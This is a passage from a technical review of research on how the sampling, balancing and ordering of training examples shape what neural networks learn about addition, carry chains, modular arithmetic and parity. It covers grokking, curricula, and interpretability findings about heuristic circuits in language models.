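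The same reasoning suggests why sampling might matter for ordinary addition. Suppose a network combines the two-column heuristic with a table of exceptions. Only 3.6% of random ten-digit problems add to the table, but 73% of balanced ones do, so balanced sampling makes the table grow about 20 times as fast. With the toy penalties, and an extra penalty of 50 for the general algorithm, the crossover falls from about 35,000 random problems to about 1,700 balanced ones. This is an extrapolation, because Varma and colleagues compare the general circuit only with full memorisation. It also ignores the possibility that the network shortens its table by learning to look back one more column.

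### Delays without weight decay

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that networks can also grok without weight decay, which their theory does not explain. They suggest that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob worked out one such case exactly.

In their model, each input contains one core feature that always reveals the label (+1 or −1), but at a small size ε, along with d features of pure noise. The network's output is

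u v × core feature + weighted sum of the noise features.

The noise doesn't help predict the labels of new examples, but in any finite training set it correlates with the labels by chance, and the network quickly uses these correlations to fit the training data. The core feature's coefficient grows slowly because it is a product of two weights that start small.

Fitting the noise also slows the core feature down, much as in gradient starvation. With n training examples, the noise features can account for a fraction d/n of the variation in the labels, which leaves only 1 − d/n to drive learning of the core feature. The basic timescale of the delay is therefore

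1 / (2ε(1 − d/n)).

With ε = 0.01 and 360 noise features, the timescale is 500 units of training time for 400 examples and 100 for 720 examples. The full delay is this timescale multiplied by a logarithmic factor that depends on the starting weights and the target accuracy.

More examples can change whether the network generalises, as well as how long the delay lasts. When the noise features outnumber the examples, the network can fit every label using noise alone, and test accuracy ends at chance. Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking in this model, and too much of it prevents generalisation. With 400 examples and ε = 0.01, the core coefficient has to reach about 0.83 for 95% test accuracy, but a weight decay of 0.001 drives it to zero. Manir and Rupa also found that their networks failed to generalise with too much weight decay or too little. With too little, the delay may have exceeded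 the length of training.

Gning and Dohmatob varied how many examples the network was trained on, but not which kinds. Their model is also given the core feature, whereas a network learning parity or carrying has to find the useful combination of inputs.

### Thinning out one kind of example

In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) made some kinds of training example rarer than others. Their artificial data had four classes, each with two subclasses, and every subclass was a cloud of points equally far from all the others. They reduced the number of examples in some subclasses to a fraction f of the number in the rest, keeping the total fixed. For example, with 2,000 examples, f = 0.2 and one subclass reduced in each class, the reduced subclasses had 84 examples each and the others had 416.

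When the thinned subclasses were removed entirely, test accuracy stayed on a low plateau. When 20% of the usual number remained, the networks generalised, but only long after fitting the training data. In larger sets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, grokking still occurred with fractions as small as 1% or 5%. At 1%, a set of 4,000 has about ten examples of each rare subclass and 990 of each common one.

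A few rare examples therefore changed the final result, and their scarcity was associated with a delay. The effect of a missing subclass depended on which other subclasses lay near it. In a second dataset, each class had ten subclasses that lay closer to one another than to those of other classes. Networks trained on it still generalised, though late, even when some subclasses were missing. Carry chains may be more like the second dataset, since a chain of length 6 has a lot in common with one of length 5, but only if the network has learned something about chains that it can extend to longer ones.

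Carvalho and colleagues conclude that grokking results mainly from differences between the training and test distributions. Their experiments support the narrower claim that such differences can produce grokking under their settings. They multiplied the initial weights by eight in every run, and Varma and colleagues cite earlier work in which very large initial weights produced grokking on non-algorithmic tasks. Grokking also occurs on modular arithmetic when the training and test problems come from one random split, with no deliberate imbalance.

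Carvalho and colleagues report accuracy curves and leave the study of the networks' weights to future work, so we can't tell whether the rare examples led the networks to a new computation or only moved an existing boundary. They also note that overall test performance can improve a lot while remaining poor on particular subcategories, so a late rise in average accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the rare cases.

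### Balancing the numbers in the training set

AlQuabeh, Bojković and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, traced part of the delay in generalising to the embedding layer, which stores a list of adjustable values, called an embedding, for each number the network can receive. A number's embedding gets a useful gradient only when that number appears in the batch, while weight decay shrinks every embedding at every step. The embedding of a rare number therefore receives fewer corrections than that of a common one, but the same amount of shrinkage.

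In one study, researchers trained two-layer networks without attention on 30% of all problems in a modular arithmetic task, choosing the problems in three ways. A uniform split spread the combinations of numbers evenly across the training and test sets, a random split left the choice to chance, and a skewed split deliberately favoured some numbers. Networks usually generalised sooner with the uniform split than with the random one, but the difference shrank as batches grew and had almost disappeared at 512 examples per batch.

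Batch size would matter because small random batches leave out many numbers. If there are 97 equally common numbers and each problem uses two, the probability that a given number is missing from a batch of 64 problems is (96/97)¹²⁸, or about 27%. For a batch of 512, it is about 1 in 40,000. Large random batches already contain nearly every number, so balancing them adds little.

The uniform split thus shortened the delay without changing the networks' final test accuracy. Networks trained on the skewed split fitted their training data but settled at a lower test accuracy. This could be because of the rare updates that AlQuabeh and colleagues describe, or simply because the skewed training set contained little information about some of the numbers in the test.

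Rare updates can't be the whole cause of grokking. Manir and Rupa used the entire training set as a single batch, so every number was almost certainly present at every step, yet their networks still took tens of thousands of steps to generalise. AlQuabeh and colleagues also shortened the delay without changing the data, by giving the embeddings a learning rate ten times that of the other weights. Their uniform split differs from the stratified sampling described for carry chains because it equalises how often each number appears, but not how often each kind of difficulty does.

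### Changing only the order of the examples

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) compares four two-layer transformers that started from identical weights and were trained on addition modulo 9,973. The training set had 300,000 problems, about 0.3% of the total. Every network saw the same examples the same number of times per pass, and only the order differed.

| Order of the training examples | Test accuracy | Passes through the data |
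|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, the same on every pass | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random order, repeated on every pass | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random order on every pass | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by answer, the same on every pass | 0.01% (chance) | 5,000 |

The network that saw its training examples in a new order on each pass memorised all of them, but the one that saw them sorted by answer did not.

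LeDoux explains the difference using the way successive training steps interact. Suppose the network trains on batch A and then on batch B. The first step moves the weights, so the gradient for B is slightly different from what it would have been:

new gradient for B ≈ old gradient for B − η H (gradient for A),

where η is the learning rate and H describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. If the order changes on every pass, the extra terms point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. If the order stays the same, they can accumulate. By LeDoux's measurements, effects of ordering made up between 83% and 89% of the gradient's size in all four networks. Their size therefore does not predict whether a network will generalise, and the explanation depends on whether they add up in a useful direction.

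The embeddings give the best evidence that the order of the examples affected what the networks learned. In the network trained on the sorted remainders, the strongest pattern in the embeddings was a wave with frequency 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99 and rounded. This wave was already the strongest after three passes. The same frequency emerged with all six random seeds, each of which also used a different sample of problems. Both networks reached a general solution, but the one trained with a repeated random order developed different frequencies in its embeddings.

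The accuracy curves show that the right order shortens the grokking delay, although LeDoux also claims that it eliminates the delay. With the sorted remainders, training accuracy reached 90% after about 140 passes, while test accuracy stayed below 5% until about pass 200. LeDoux argues that during this gap the network was building a general solution rather than memorising, and that the solution still had too few frequencies to give correct answers on new problems. The early appearance of frequency 101 fits this account, but the network may also have been memorising at the same time.

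The comparison has other weaknesses. LeDoux ran the reshuffled version with only one seed and lowered its learning rate almost to zero by the end, so it might have generalised with a different schedule or more training. One of the six seeds with the sorted order also stalled at 20–25% test accuracy. Each batch takes the next 256 examples, so repeating an order also repeats the same batches, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of which examples share a batch.

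Order had a much smaller effect when data was less scarce. On addition modulo 97, with 26.5% of the problems in the training set, networks generalised with both fixed and reshuffled orders, and order affected only how long they took. With strong weight decay, they took 230 passes on average with a fixed order and 253 with reshuffling. With weaker weight decay, they took 1,206 passes with a repeated random order and 1,776 with reshuffling.

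Repeating one random order of the training examples may also suit modular arithmetic unusually well. LeDoux points out that any fixed sequence of the numbers from 0 to 9,972 contains some periodic pattern, and that a network needs periodic patterns to add modulo 9,973. Carry chains have no obvious connection of this kind to the order of the examples, so repeating one order might not help a network learn to carry.

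## What models learn from randomly drawn arithmetic problems

Errors on rare strata don't by themselves show that a model relies on heuristics or that it has learned no general algorithm, though researchers sometimes draw these conclusions from them. A stratified test is enough to show the errors. To establish that a model uses a heuristic, researchers have to find it inside the network and show that interfering with it changes the answers. Showing that a model has no general algorithm is hardest, because the network could contain one that doesn't control the answer in a particular test.

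### Long sums and long carries

The Neural GPU is an early network that applies the same few layers once for every symbol in its input, so it does more computation on longer numbers. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained it on 20-digit numbers and tested it on much longer ones. Their models got more than 99% of random sums right, even though a single wrong digit in a 100-digit answer counted as a failure. But most of the decimal models became unreliable when a carry had to travel more than about six digits. Random tests would rarely reveal this, because only about 1 in 24,000 random 100-digit sums has a carry chain of length 7 or more.

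Price and colleagues then trained a decimal model with 1,121 different random seeds and measured the carry length at which each one began to get more than half the problems wrong. For 94% of the models, this was between 7 and 9 digits. For another 5.5% it was at least 33, longer than any number in training, and the best model reached 112. So the same training distribution usually led to a rule that worked only for short carries, but occasionally to one that worked for much longer carries.

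Adding training problems with long carries raised the limit on the length of carry the model could handle, but didn't remove it. The model usually got 20-digit carries right, the longest that fit into its training numbers, but not 30-digit carries.

Multiplication models also sometimes failed on small numbers padded with zeros. One with an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded this way. Models with different seeds failed on different padded problems, so averaging several models removes these errors. But all of them failed on long carries. The padding errors therefore seem to come from chance differences between training runs, while the carry errors probably come from something the models share, such as their data or architecture.

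Price and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the true algorithm as well as hoped. Their tests are good evidence that the models make errors on rare types of problems, but the researchers did not look inside the networks to see what they had learned instead.

### How far ahead language models look

Pretrained language models learn arithmetic largely from ordinary text. That text is not a uniform random sample of addition problems, but there is no reason to expect it to favour long carry chains. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, three open models from 2023 and 2024. The paper proposes that these models write each digit after looking only one column ahead. If that column sums to nine, the proposed rule picks one of the two possible carries at random. This rule is almost the same as the one-column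 version of the heuristic described earlier, except that the earlier heuristic assumed no carry in such cases.

To test the proposal, they wrote 100 three-digit sums for each possible way a carry can affect the hundreds digit. Mistral and Gemma write one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds, and got that digit right this often:

| Kind of sum | Example | One-column rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
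|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens produce a carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens sum to nine and pass on a carry | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Tens sum to nine and receive no carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

The models made most of their errors where the rule predicts them, but did better than the rule. The last two kinds of sum are indistinguishable without the units, so any rule that ignores the units should average about 50% across them. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so both must have used the units to some extent.

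Baeumel and colleagues also compare the models' overall accuracy with a prediction of 97.4% for the rule. They calculated this prediction as if all 19 possible column sums were equally common. With random digits, a column sums to nine one time in ten, which lowers the prediction to 95%. Mistral scored 94.6% and Gemma 97.1%, rising to 97.5% and 98.0% when the prompt included a worked example, so the models' accuracy matches the rule less closely than the original comparison suggests.

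Another test used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal state. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the hundreds digit, probes identified the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and did much better on the tens digit. This is consistent with a short lookahead, but all a model needs from the units column to get the hundreds digit right is whether it produces a carry, which the probes did not measure directly.

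Llama-3 writes three digits as one token and was accurate on all of these sums. It answers six-digit sums in two tokens, and its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds.

A short lookahead is much less useful for adding more than two numbers. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 if the carry from the units is 0 or 1, and 3 if it is larger. This uncertainty affects 30% of columns with four random numbers, compared with 10% with two. As more numbers were added, Mistral and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the lookahead rule predicts, though it was lower than predicted for eight or more numbers.

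These results show that the models err on particular strata, plausibly because their lookahead is short. Baeumel and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the models' internal states, and they leave open whether larger models in the same families look further ahead.

### Heuristics in individual neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) intervened on Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J as the models solved short problems such as 226 − 68. They used activation patching, which means running the model on one problem while replacing one of its internal states with the same state from a run on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the replacement lowers the probability of 158, the answer to the first problem, or raises that of 38, the answer to the second, that part of the network helps to produce the answer.

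In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and later layers computed the answer. Keeping only this circuit and setting everything else to its average value preserved 96% of the full model's performance, on a measure based on the model's score for the correct answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to compute the answers.

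Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One activated on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns in only one of the two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such heuristic. They counted a match when the problems that activated the neuron overlapped by at least 60% with those the heuristic covers.

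They then switched off all the neurons belonging to one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that heuristic covers, and by less on other problems. Accuracy fell further when they chose which neurons to switch off for each problem. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

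This is strong causal evidence that the models use heuristics. It also suggests that they had no backup method for these problems, because a method that didn't need the missing neurons would still have got some answers right. It is harder to say whether the heuristics together amount to a general algorithm. Only one number between 150 and 159 ends in 8, so a neuron that detects the range and another that detects the last digit could together determine the answer. Enough rules of this kind could cover every problem up to 1,000 without working on anything larger.

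A shortage of rules did not cause the models' mistakes. On average, Llama3-8B had more relevant heuristic neurons for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint they found with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000. The heuristics developed gradually and accounted for most of the correct answers throughout. There was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. This is consistent with the model learning simple rules early and continuing to refine them.

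We cannot tell from the study how these models handle carry chains. Llama3 reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input has no separate columns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read digits one by one might work differently. They also searched for the circuit using only problems that the model answered correctly.

### Why random sums teach the leading digit first

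Researchers who train small transformers from scratch know exactly what the training data contains. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 10 million parameters on a million sums of four random numbers below 1,000. The models learned the leading digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the units digit first, the order in which people work out carries.

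The explanation Zhao and colleagues propose starts with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In a random sum, a single input digit gives information only about the leading digit of the answer. But once the model can predict the carry out of a column, the digits in that column become informative about the answer's digit there. For example, if four tens digits sum to 30 or more and one of them is a 3, the other three must all be 9. The carry from the units is at most 3, so the tens digit of the answer can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

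To test this, they replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. Models writing the units first then got each of the lower digits wrong about 90% of the time, no better than guessing. The same thing happened when the training answers were correct but the thousands digit was left out of the loss, so random labels can't be the whole reason for the failure. In this format, the network seems to need to learn the leading digit before it can learn the rest.

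Zhao and colleagues also trained separate models to add two, three or four random numbers, again writing the units first. They selected checkpoints with over 97% accuracy on random sums and tested them on three unusual kinds:

| Test | Example | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry from every column | 999 + 999 | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Numbers with the same first two digits | 314 + 316 + 311 + 319 | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
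| Answer within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 890 + 109 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

The first test covers rare cases only when the sums have more than two numbers. About 13% of random two-number sums produce the largest carry in every column, compared with 0.6% of three-number sums and 0.01% of four-number sums. A million random four-number sums contain only about a hundred such problems, yet the model still got 95% right, so rarity alone doesn't make a model fail.

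These problems may also be easier than they look. In 999 + 999, every column produces its own carry, so even the two-column heuristic gives the right answer. Answers near 1,000 are a better test because they often involve columns that sum to nine. But the numbers have only three digits, and writing the units first makes carries easier. The small drop in accuracy here is not comparable to the Neural GPU's collapse on long carries.

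The failure was much clearer in sorting. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to sort four random numbers between 0 and 9,999, and it reached perfect accuracy on new random problems. When the four numbers all had different lengths, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920, its accuracy was below 10%. Fewer than two in 100,000 random problems are of this kind. On four-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit, its accuracy stayed at about 70%.

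These experiments link the training distribution to what the models learn first and, for sorting, to what they fail to learn. Zhao and colleagues treat the networks as black boxes, so their experiments do not identify the circuits that produce the errors.

### Multiplication and the layout of numbers

Long multiplication combines distant digits on almost every problem, so its difficulty doesn't depend on rare carry chains. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands column adds four products of digits and a carry from the lower columns. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a model that learned the necessary long-range dependencies through implicit chain of thought, a training method that starts with written intermediate steps and gradually removes them. The paper concludes that standard training by gradient descent on next-token prediction does not encourage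 a transformer to learn these dependencies.

The successful model is evidence that a transformer can represent the necessary computation. When ordinary training fails to produce that computation, the cause may therefore be how gradient descent searches for solutions. Gradient descent could settle on a partial solution that small changes to the weights don't improve, even though a much better one exists.

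*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a single row, not from multiplication itself. Laying out the digit products in a two-dimensional grid reduces the calculation to repeated steps between neighbouring cells, for which a network with 321 parameters is enough. Price and colleagues had found that lining up the digits of the two numbers helped small Neural GPUs learn addition but made multiplication harder.

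Both explanations concern how a network is trained or how it receives the numbers, so a failure on multiplication is weak evidence that random sampling underrepresented the important cases.

### Errors from a model that can do the whole calculation

A masked diffusion model starts with a blank answer and can fill in the digits in any order, but it usually fills in the digits it is most confident about first. *The Confidence Shortcut* tests how this order affects addition, using a small two-layer model with 350,000 parameters. If the model's 20,000 training sums were uniformly random, almost certainly none contained a run of eight or more columns that each sum to nine.

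The model got every ordinary sum right. When the problems contained runs of at least 28 such columns, it still scored 99.2% in its usual order. The same model scored 100% on every run length tested when it had to fill in the units first and work left. Its weights had not changed, so the order alone caused the errors.

The answer digit just above a run of nines depends on the carry that comes through the run. In its wrong answers, the model instead used the carry out of that digit's own column. In one example, the column held 5 and 1 and received a carry, so the correct digit was 7. The column sends out no carry, and the model wrote 6. It often filled in such digits while most of the run was still blank.

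This model therefore made errors on a rare type of problem and followed a recognisable heuristic, but it could do the whole calculation when it worked in the right order. LLaDA-8B Base, a masked diffusion model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens of text, showed the same contrast. It failed on 8.5% of 200 sums with runs of 28 when it chose the order, and on none when it started with the units.

Two other training methods made the small model's errors more common. PUMA trains on partly completed answers that the model produced by filling in its most confident digits first. Accuracy on the longest runs fell to 90.8%, but starting with the units digit restored it to 100%. PAPL gives more weight to digits that the model already predicts well. With a moderate setting, the model scored 99.9% on ordinary sums but 2.6% on the longest runs, and starting with the units digit raised the latter to only 3%.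 The case that the general computation is missing is much stronger for the PAPL model, although failure in two orders doesn't rule out that part of it remains in the weights.

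## How resampling and curricula change the training signal

Oversampling rare strata shifts the training signal in the opposite direction from PAPL, which favours digits the model already predicts well. Oversampling could help because the network sees more rare cases, because it sees them earlier, or because it changes which parts of the input predict the answer. Most experiments change more than one of these at once, so a gain in accuracy rarely shows which one mattered.

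### The loss as a sum over strata

Let pₛ be the share of training examples in stratum s, and Lₛ the network's average loss on that stratum. The total loss is

L = Σ pₛ Lₛ,

and its gradient is the same weighted sum of the strata's gradients. Stratified sampling replaces each pₛ with a chosen share qₛ. This multiplies the stratum's contribution to the loss and to the gradient by qₛ/pₛ. (Reweighting by the same factor gives the same gradient on average.) For ten-digit sums, balanced sampling has these effects:

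| Longest carry chain | Share of random problems (pₛ) | Share of balanced problems (qₛ) | qₛ/pₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.1% | 36 |
| 1 | 64.6% | 9.1% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 31.6% | 9.1% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 3.3% | 9.1% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.29% | 9.1% | 32 |
| 5 | 0.025% | 9.1% | 370 |
| 6 or more | 0.00225% | 45% | 20,000 |

A rule that looks back five columns fails only on chains of length 6 or more, so balanced sampling raises its error rate from 0.00225% to 45%. The network also trains on only about a seventh as many problems with just the simplest carries, those whose longest chain is 1.

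Random sampling produces a chain of length 6 or more about once in 44,000 problems, or once in 44 batches of 1,000, so on most training steps these problems contribute nothing to the gradient. A balanced batch of the same size contains about 455 of them, including about 91 chains of length 10. Under random sampling, a chain of length 10 appears in about one batch in 2.2 million.

If a network can represent the general algorithm, that algorithm minimises the loss whatever the strata's shares are, as long as none is zero, because it gets every stratum right. Sampling changes how fast the loss on each stratum falls. If the network is too small for the general algorithm, sampling also affects which strata it gets wrong. In the small model of the carry formula, the weights started growing at different rates only because some terms were rarer, so a sampler that made the terms equally common would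 make all the weights start growing at the same rate.

### Balanced chains create a new correlation

In random problems, when two adjacent columns both sum to nine, a carry arrives from the column to their right just under half the time. In the balanced mixture, most such pairs lie inside a long carry chain, so a carry arrives about 99% of the time.

A network could exploit this without looking back any further by keeping the two-column heuristic but assuming a carry, instead of no carry, when both columns sum to nine. I estimate from the eleven strata that this rule fails on about 4% of balanced problems, compared with 73% for the original heuristic.

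Neither version is a general algorithm. To remove the new shortcut, a sampler would also need to include many long runs of nines that receive no carry.

### Why biased bits reveal a parity

Changes in correlation are easiest to calculate for parity. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, the parity of k bits is their product. When 1 and −1 are equally likely, any single bit agrees with the parity exactly half the time. If each bit is instead independently 1 nine times out of ten, its mean μ is 0.8. In a parity of three bits, each bit then agrees with the parity 82% of the time, because the product of the other two is 1 that often.

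Irrelevant bits also agree with the parity more than half the time, simply because both are usually 1. Covariance removes this effect:

covariance = average of (bit × parity) − (average bit) × (average parity).

If the bit is part of the parity, multiplying the two cancels the bit and leaves the product of the other k − 1 bits. The covariance is therefore

μ^(k−1) − μ × μ^k = μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²).

When independent ±1 bits each have mean μ, the covariance between a parity of k bits and any one of those bits is μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²). For k = 3 and μ = 0.8, this is 0.64 × 0.36 ≈ 0.23. For unbiased bits (μ = 0), it is zero whenever k is at least 2. A bit outside the parity has zero covariance with it at any bias. Early in training, the gradient on a bit's weight depends largely on this covariance, so biased inputs let gradient descent find the relevant bits one at a time.

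Too much bias reduces the covariance, because bits that are nearly always 1 hardly vary. The covariance is largest when μ² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), which gives a mean of about 0.71 for three bits and 0.95 for 20.

### Finding the relevant bits before the rule

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, used this effect to design a curriculum that trains the network first on biased inputs and then on unbiased ones. The test inputs are also unbiased. They proved that a two-layer network trained this way can learn a parity of k bits, for any even k, using computation that grows as a fixed power of d, the number of input bits. Without a curriculum, gradient methods of limited precision need computation that grows as d raised to a power proportional to k.

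The proof trains the network's first layer on a single large batch of biased inputs, which identifies the relevant bits, and then trains only the second layer on unbiased inputs. It also relies on specially chosen starting weights and learning rates. With a standard loss function, the bound is roughly d¹⁹, which is useful for describing how the difficulty grows but not for estimating training time. A less common loss that directly rewards covariance with the label lowers the bound to about d³k⁸.

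The experiments used ordinary training of both layers. In one, a network with 100 hidden neurons had to learn the parity of 20 bits out of 100. During the first stage, each bit was 1 with probability 39/40 and −1 otherwise, giving a mean of 0.95, almost exactly where the covariance peaks. The network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs, while one trained only on unbiased inputs was still no better than guessing after 25,000.

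Throughout the first stage, the network's error on unbiased inputs stayed at the level of guessing, even though it learned to fit the biased ones. After the switch, that error quickly fell to zero. Biased inputs contain 2.5 bits equal to −1 on average, and unbiased inputs contain 50, so the first stage included almost no inputs like those in the test. By the end of that stage, the network had learned a shortcut that used the right bits, but its accuracy on unbiased inputs did not yet reflect this progress.

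Cornacchia and Mossel also varied the bias of the first stage for a parity of 10 bits. Training was fastest when the bias was strong but not extreme. It took more than 100,000 steps when the bits were nearly unbiased or almost always the same. The covariance formula predicts slow learning in both cases.

Training on easy examples first can also lead a network to rely on the wrong input bits. Cornacchia and Mossel define a Hamming mixture as a function that computes one parity when few of the input bits are 1, and the parity of an entirely different set of bits otherwise. They proved that for every curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a Hamming mixture that no fully connected network of reasonable size can learn efficiently when trained on that curriculum using gradient descent with added noise. They conjecture that a curriculum that changes the bias of the input bits continuously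 would work. Easy examples therefore prepare a network for hard ones only if the correct outputs for both depend on the same parts of the input. Addition meets this condition because short and long carry chains follow the same rule.

### Curriculum and random order on the same data

In that comparison, the curriculum network trained on a kind of input that was missing from the other network's data. By contrast, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) gave both networks the same data in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*. A small fraction ρ of the inputs were sparse, with few bits equal to −1, and the rest were dense, with about half their bits equal to −1. The curriculum network trained first on the sparse inputs, which were identified by counting the −1s, and then on all the inputs.

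Dense inputs weaken the useful correlation. For a parity of five bits and sparse inputs whose bits have a mean of 0.98, each relevant bit has a covariance of 0.037 with the parity. If only 1% of the inputs are sparse, the difference in covariance between relevant and irrelevant bits falls to 0.01 × 0.037, or 0.00037. A network that trains on the inputs in random order must detect this difference despite the noise from the dense inputs.

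Abbe and colleagues proved that the curriculum saves training steps when sparse inputs are rare enough. For example, suppose the fraction of sparse inputs, ρ, is below 1/d⁴, where d is the number of input bits. With 100 input bits, that is fewer than one sparse input in 100 million. A two-layer network with the curriculum can then learn the parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to d, while a fully connected network of similar size trained in random order needs at least on the order of d² steps. The lower bound covers only gradient descent with added noise and parities of at least six bits. Nobody has proved a similar bound for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

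The experiments covered less extreme cases. A network with four hidden layers, all trained together, learned a parity of five bits out of 100. With fresh examples at every step, the curriculum took the same number of steps at every value of ρ, while training in random order took longer as ρ fell. With fixed training sets, the curriculum saved the most examples at ρ = 0.01. When sparse inputs were very rare, random-order training needed about a million examples, which was also enough with dense inputs alone. The network can therefore learn the parity without single-bit correlations, but only with much more data.

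The curriculum changes how often the network sees sparse inputs as well as when it sees them, because the network trains on them until it fits them and then sees them again in the full dataset. (LeDoux's experiments on modular addition are a better test of order, since every network there saw each example equally often.) The results for different values of ρ help to separate these effects. At ρ = 0.5, the curriculum was slower than random order. Since the curriculum's speed did not depend on ρ, an unordered half-and-half mixture must have been faster than the curriculum at any ρ. For this task, the most important factor seems to be that sparse inputs make up a large part of the gradient early in training. Either showing them first or including more of them throughout achieves this.

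The benefit also depends on the target function. The curriculum helped when the target was a five-bit parity plus 0.5 times a six-bit parity that contained the same five bits. When the two parities shared at most a few bits, it sped up learning of only the five-bit term.

In that test, the two parities had no bits in common. The curriculum hardly helped with a two-bit parity plus a six-bit one. Abbe and colleagues suggest that their curriculum mainly helps a network learn the term with the lowest degree.

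### The degree curriculum

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) introduced another approach, the degree curriculum, which raises the number of −1s in several steps. It uses neural networks' tendency to learn the lowest-degree function that fits the training data.

Take the parity of three bits, and suppose that every training input has at most one −1. The parity then equals

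x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2,

which gives 1 when all three bits are 1 and −1 when one of them is −1. This function has degree 1, while the true parity has degree 3. On inputs with two −1s, it gives −3 when the right answer is 1. More generally, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proved that if no training input has more than r bits equal to −1, exactly one function of degree r or less fits the data. For a parity of more than r bits, that function is badly wrong on the inputs left out of training. When they trained a network on a 15-bit parity and lowered the limit on the number of −1s, it gave less weight to the true parity and more to low-degree terms.

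The degree-1 function above uses exactly the three relevant bits, although it fails to generalise on its own. When the curriculum introduces inputs with two −1s, the network needs to add products of pairs of those bits to a function that already depends on them. Each stage makes the previous function wrong but keeps the bits it relied on. Cornacchia and Mossel report that this reduced the number of examples needed to learn parities with few input bits in experiments, although there is no proof for the curriculum itself.

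Carry chains have a similar structure, since raising the maximum chain length by one introduces one more term of the carry formula. But if the last stage still limits the length, the network could learn a rule that works only up to that length.

### Mixing easy and hard sums

For addition, an obvious curriculum starts with short numbers and moves on to longer ones. Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, tested it on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one character at a time and has a memory of fixed size. The network learned to add two numbers, to repeat a sequence of digits, and to predict the output of short Python programs. They compared four schedules:

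- Baseline: every example has the full target length.
- Naive curriculum: training starts with one-digit numbers and adds a digit whenever progress stops.
- Mixed: each example has a random length between one digit and the target.
- Combined: each example comes from either the naive curriculum or the mixed schedule.

For programs, the schedules also varied how deeply operations were nested. The naive curriculum sometimes did worse than the baseline on this task, while the combined schedule beat the baseline in every setting. On nine-digit addition, the combined schedule reached 99% accuracy, far above the naive curriculum. On repeating digits, the combined and mixed schedules both beat the naive curriculum and the baseline, but neither consistently beat the other.

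Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that a network trained only on short numbers spreads them across its whole memory, then has to reorganise that memory to fit more digits. If so, including some long numbers from the start would prevent the problem. They did not examine the network's memory to test this explanation.

The 99% figure overstates the network's ability to add, because it measures accuracy per character and the network received the correct earlier digits even after making a mistake. On random sums, the two-column heuristic gets 99.5% of digits right. Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledge that simple rules could score well and that they do not know how close their network came to the correct algorithm.

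The mixed schedule also does not give more practice at long carries, because short numbers have no room for them. About 1.8 in 100,000 random nine-digit sums contain a chain of length 6 or more. If lengths are spread evenly from one to nine digits, the rate falls to 0.5 in 100,000. The improvement must therefore have another cause. Short sums may have helped the network learn which digits to add together, much as sparse inputs make it easier to learn which bits belong to a parity.

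### Copying the examples a network learns late

These curricula all require someone to decide in advance which examples are easy. Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, used the network's own early outputs instead. Their method for image classifiers, USEFUL, has four steps:

1. Train the network briefly, until its training error begins to fall more slowly.
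2. Split the examples of each class into two clusters according to the network's outputs.
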